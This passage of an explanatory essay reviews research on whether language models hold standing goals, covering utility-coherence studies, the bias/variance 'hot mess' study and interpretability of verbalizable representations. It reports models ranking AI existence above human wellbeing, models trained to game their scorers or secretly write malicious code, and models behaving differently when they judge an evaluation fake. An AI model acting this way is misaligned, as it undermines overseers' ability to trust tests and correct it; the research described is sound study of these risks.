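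They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the model should prefer x to y with probability

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the normal-distribution function that converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x has a utility of 1 with a spread of 0.6, and y has a utility of 0 with a spread of 0.8, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better such a formula predicts the answers, the more coherent the preferences are.

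Larger models had more definite and more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sets of three options formed a cycle, where the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of sets. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. They also report some values that developers had presumably tried to prevent, such as ranking an AI's existence above people's wellbeing.

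The consistency is real, but it doesn't require a goal. If we asked a model to compare the heights of 500 mountains, two at a time, its answers would form hardly any cycles, because they would all draw on the height it had stored for each mountain. That wouldn't show that the model wants mountains to be high. A model might similarly have learned roughly how good or bad each outcome sounds in the text it trained on. Mazeika and colleagues reject the idea that the models just repeat opinions, and a single ranking of 500 outcomes does suggest something more organised. But the ranking could still be knowledge about value that the model never acts on.

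A standing goal also has to stay the same across contexts. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models rank countries differently depending on the deployment setting. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared answers of different lengths and found that the values models express vary between uses and subjects. Some variation is compatible with a stable goal. For example, a man who always wants to be liked may praise Italy to one neighbour and France to another. But researchers would then have to identify the stable goal, and they can't do that from a ranking in a single context.

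Finally, a goal should affect what a model does. Suppose a model says it would rather save a forest than a museum, and we tell it that each correct answer on a test will earn money for one of them. If saving forests were one of its goals, it should try harder when the money goes to the forest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) argues that researchers need to test this link instead of assuming it. It cites work in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did a task. Advice and refusals are also things a model says, so they are closer to stated preferences than effort is.

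### A wrong goal or a hot mess

If a model did have a standing goal of its own, its failures at other tasks might follow a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' errors look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal or like a "hot mess" that serves no goal. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

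error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the proportion of the error that comes from variance. The table applies these definitions to a question whose correct answer is 10.

| Four answers to the same question | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
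|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 12, 16, 12, 16 | 16 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, adapting this measure to each kind of answer. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were still more incoherent, though about as accurate.

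Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were equally or more incoherent, though that trend was noisy. Error-incoherence is variance's share of the error, so it can rise even when a model's bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 4 to 0.5 and variance from 4 to 1, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%.

In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the transformers got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they got better at identifying the target faster than they got better at moving towards it consistently. This experiment comes closest to the question about goals because the task is to reach a target, but the target was always given.

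The researchers expect that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will more often cause something like an industrial accident than consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their stronger reason is that small deviations add up over a long sequence of actions unless something corrects them. Averaging answers from several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts, but an agent in the real world often can't go back and try again. They also argue that language models are dynamical systems, and that hardly any possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed quantity. This reason is weaker because training can find rare systems, as it does with networks that play chess well.

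The results are weaker evidence about standing goals than the title suggests. Someone who always answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia has a false belief, but may still be trying to answer correctly. Bias on a science question is therefore poor evidence of a wrong goal. Variance is also poor evidence that there is no goal, because a burglar who tries a different window every night has the same goal throughout. The measure requires a known target, so it works for goals a model is given, but nobody knows in advance what a model's standing goal would be.

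Hägele and colleagues also say that their tasks had well-specified objectives. They worry that if training rewarded the wrong thing, this error would dominate as models improved, because a capable model would learn to do the wrong thing reliably. The models they tested date from 2025.

One of their examples does bear on standing goals. When they repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response nearly every time. A model with a firm standing goal of staying switched on should answer more consistently, unless it had reasons to hide the goal. The contrast with Mazeika and colleagues' results may come partly from the format, since a model that can answer only "A" or "B" has little room to be inconsistent.

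### Words the model doesn't say

If a model had a reason to hide a goal, researchers would have to look for it in the model's internal activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a way to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. Anthropic's July 2026 summary, *A global workspace in language models*, compares these concepts to the small part of our brain activity that we have access to, which includes a plan about where to go shopping but not the adjustments that keep us upright.

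The method measures how a small change in activity in one of the model's layers affects its final layer, at the same point in the text and later. It averages this effect over 1,000 texts:

J = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t ]

Here h_t is the activity at position t in the layer under study, and h_final,t′ is the activity in the final layer at the same or a later position t′. Multiplying the model's activity by J gives a list of words that the activity generally makes the model more likely to output. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly on harder reasoning.

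When asked to count to five while introspecting deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote only the numbers, but its activity also contained the concepts "thoughts", "consciousness", "halfway" and "done". The last two tracked progress towards the goal it had been given, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. This supports the use claim, since the task had activated those concepts. Other concepts came from the input. For instance, the method showed a model recognising a bug in code it was reading, and flagging search results that contained hidden instructions aimed at it. Many parts of the network can read and write these representations, so the same concept can serve many tasks, as goal-neutral knowledge should.

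The evidence on standing goals comes from models that researchers trained to misbehave. One had learned to exploit the biases of the systems that scored it, and its activity contained the concepts "reward" and "bias". Another tended to write malicious code, and its activity contained "secretly" and "trick". These tendencies are the right place to look for standing goals because they come from training and no prompt mentions them. But "secretly" also accurately describes malicious code, so the model might represent the concept because it recognises what it is writing. To show that the concept belongs to a goal, researchers would have to remove it and see whether the model stopped writing such code while still programming normally.

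Removing a concept did change behaviour in another test. Models sometimes recognised that a safety evaluation was "fake" or "fictional", and when the researchers removed the models' representations of these concepts, new malicious tendencies could appear. So a model's behaviour in an evaluation can depend on its belief that the situation isn't real, which makes tests like Hägele and colleagues' harder to interpret. We can't tell from this result whether the hidden tendency is a goal or a habit.

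Ordinary training also has effects that last across tasks. Compared with the model that had only learned to predict text, the finished assistant showed reactions such as safety concerns while it was still reading a user's message. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. It then behaved better in the same situations when nobody interrupted it, although the training had never rewarded that behaviour. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its internal activity, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

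This is the clearest case here of something that came from training, not from a prompt, and that demonstrably affects what the model does. But honesty is a way of pursuing any goal rather than an outcome to bring about, so the experiment is better evidence for standing dispositions than for standing goals.
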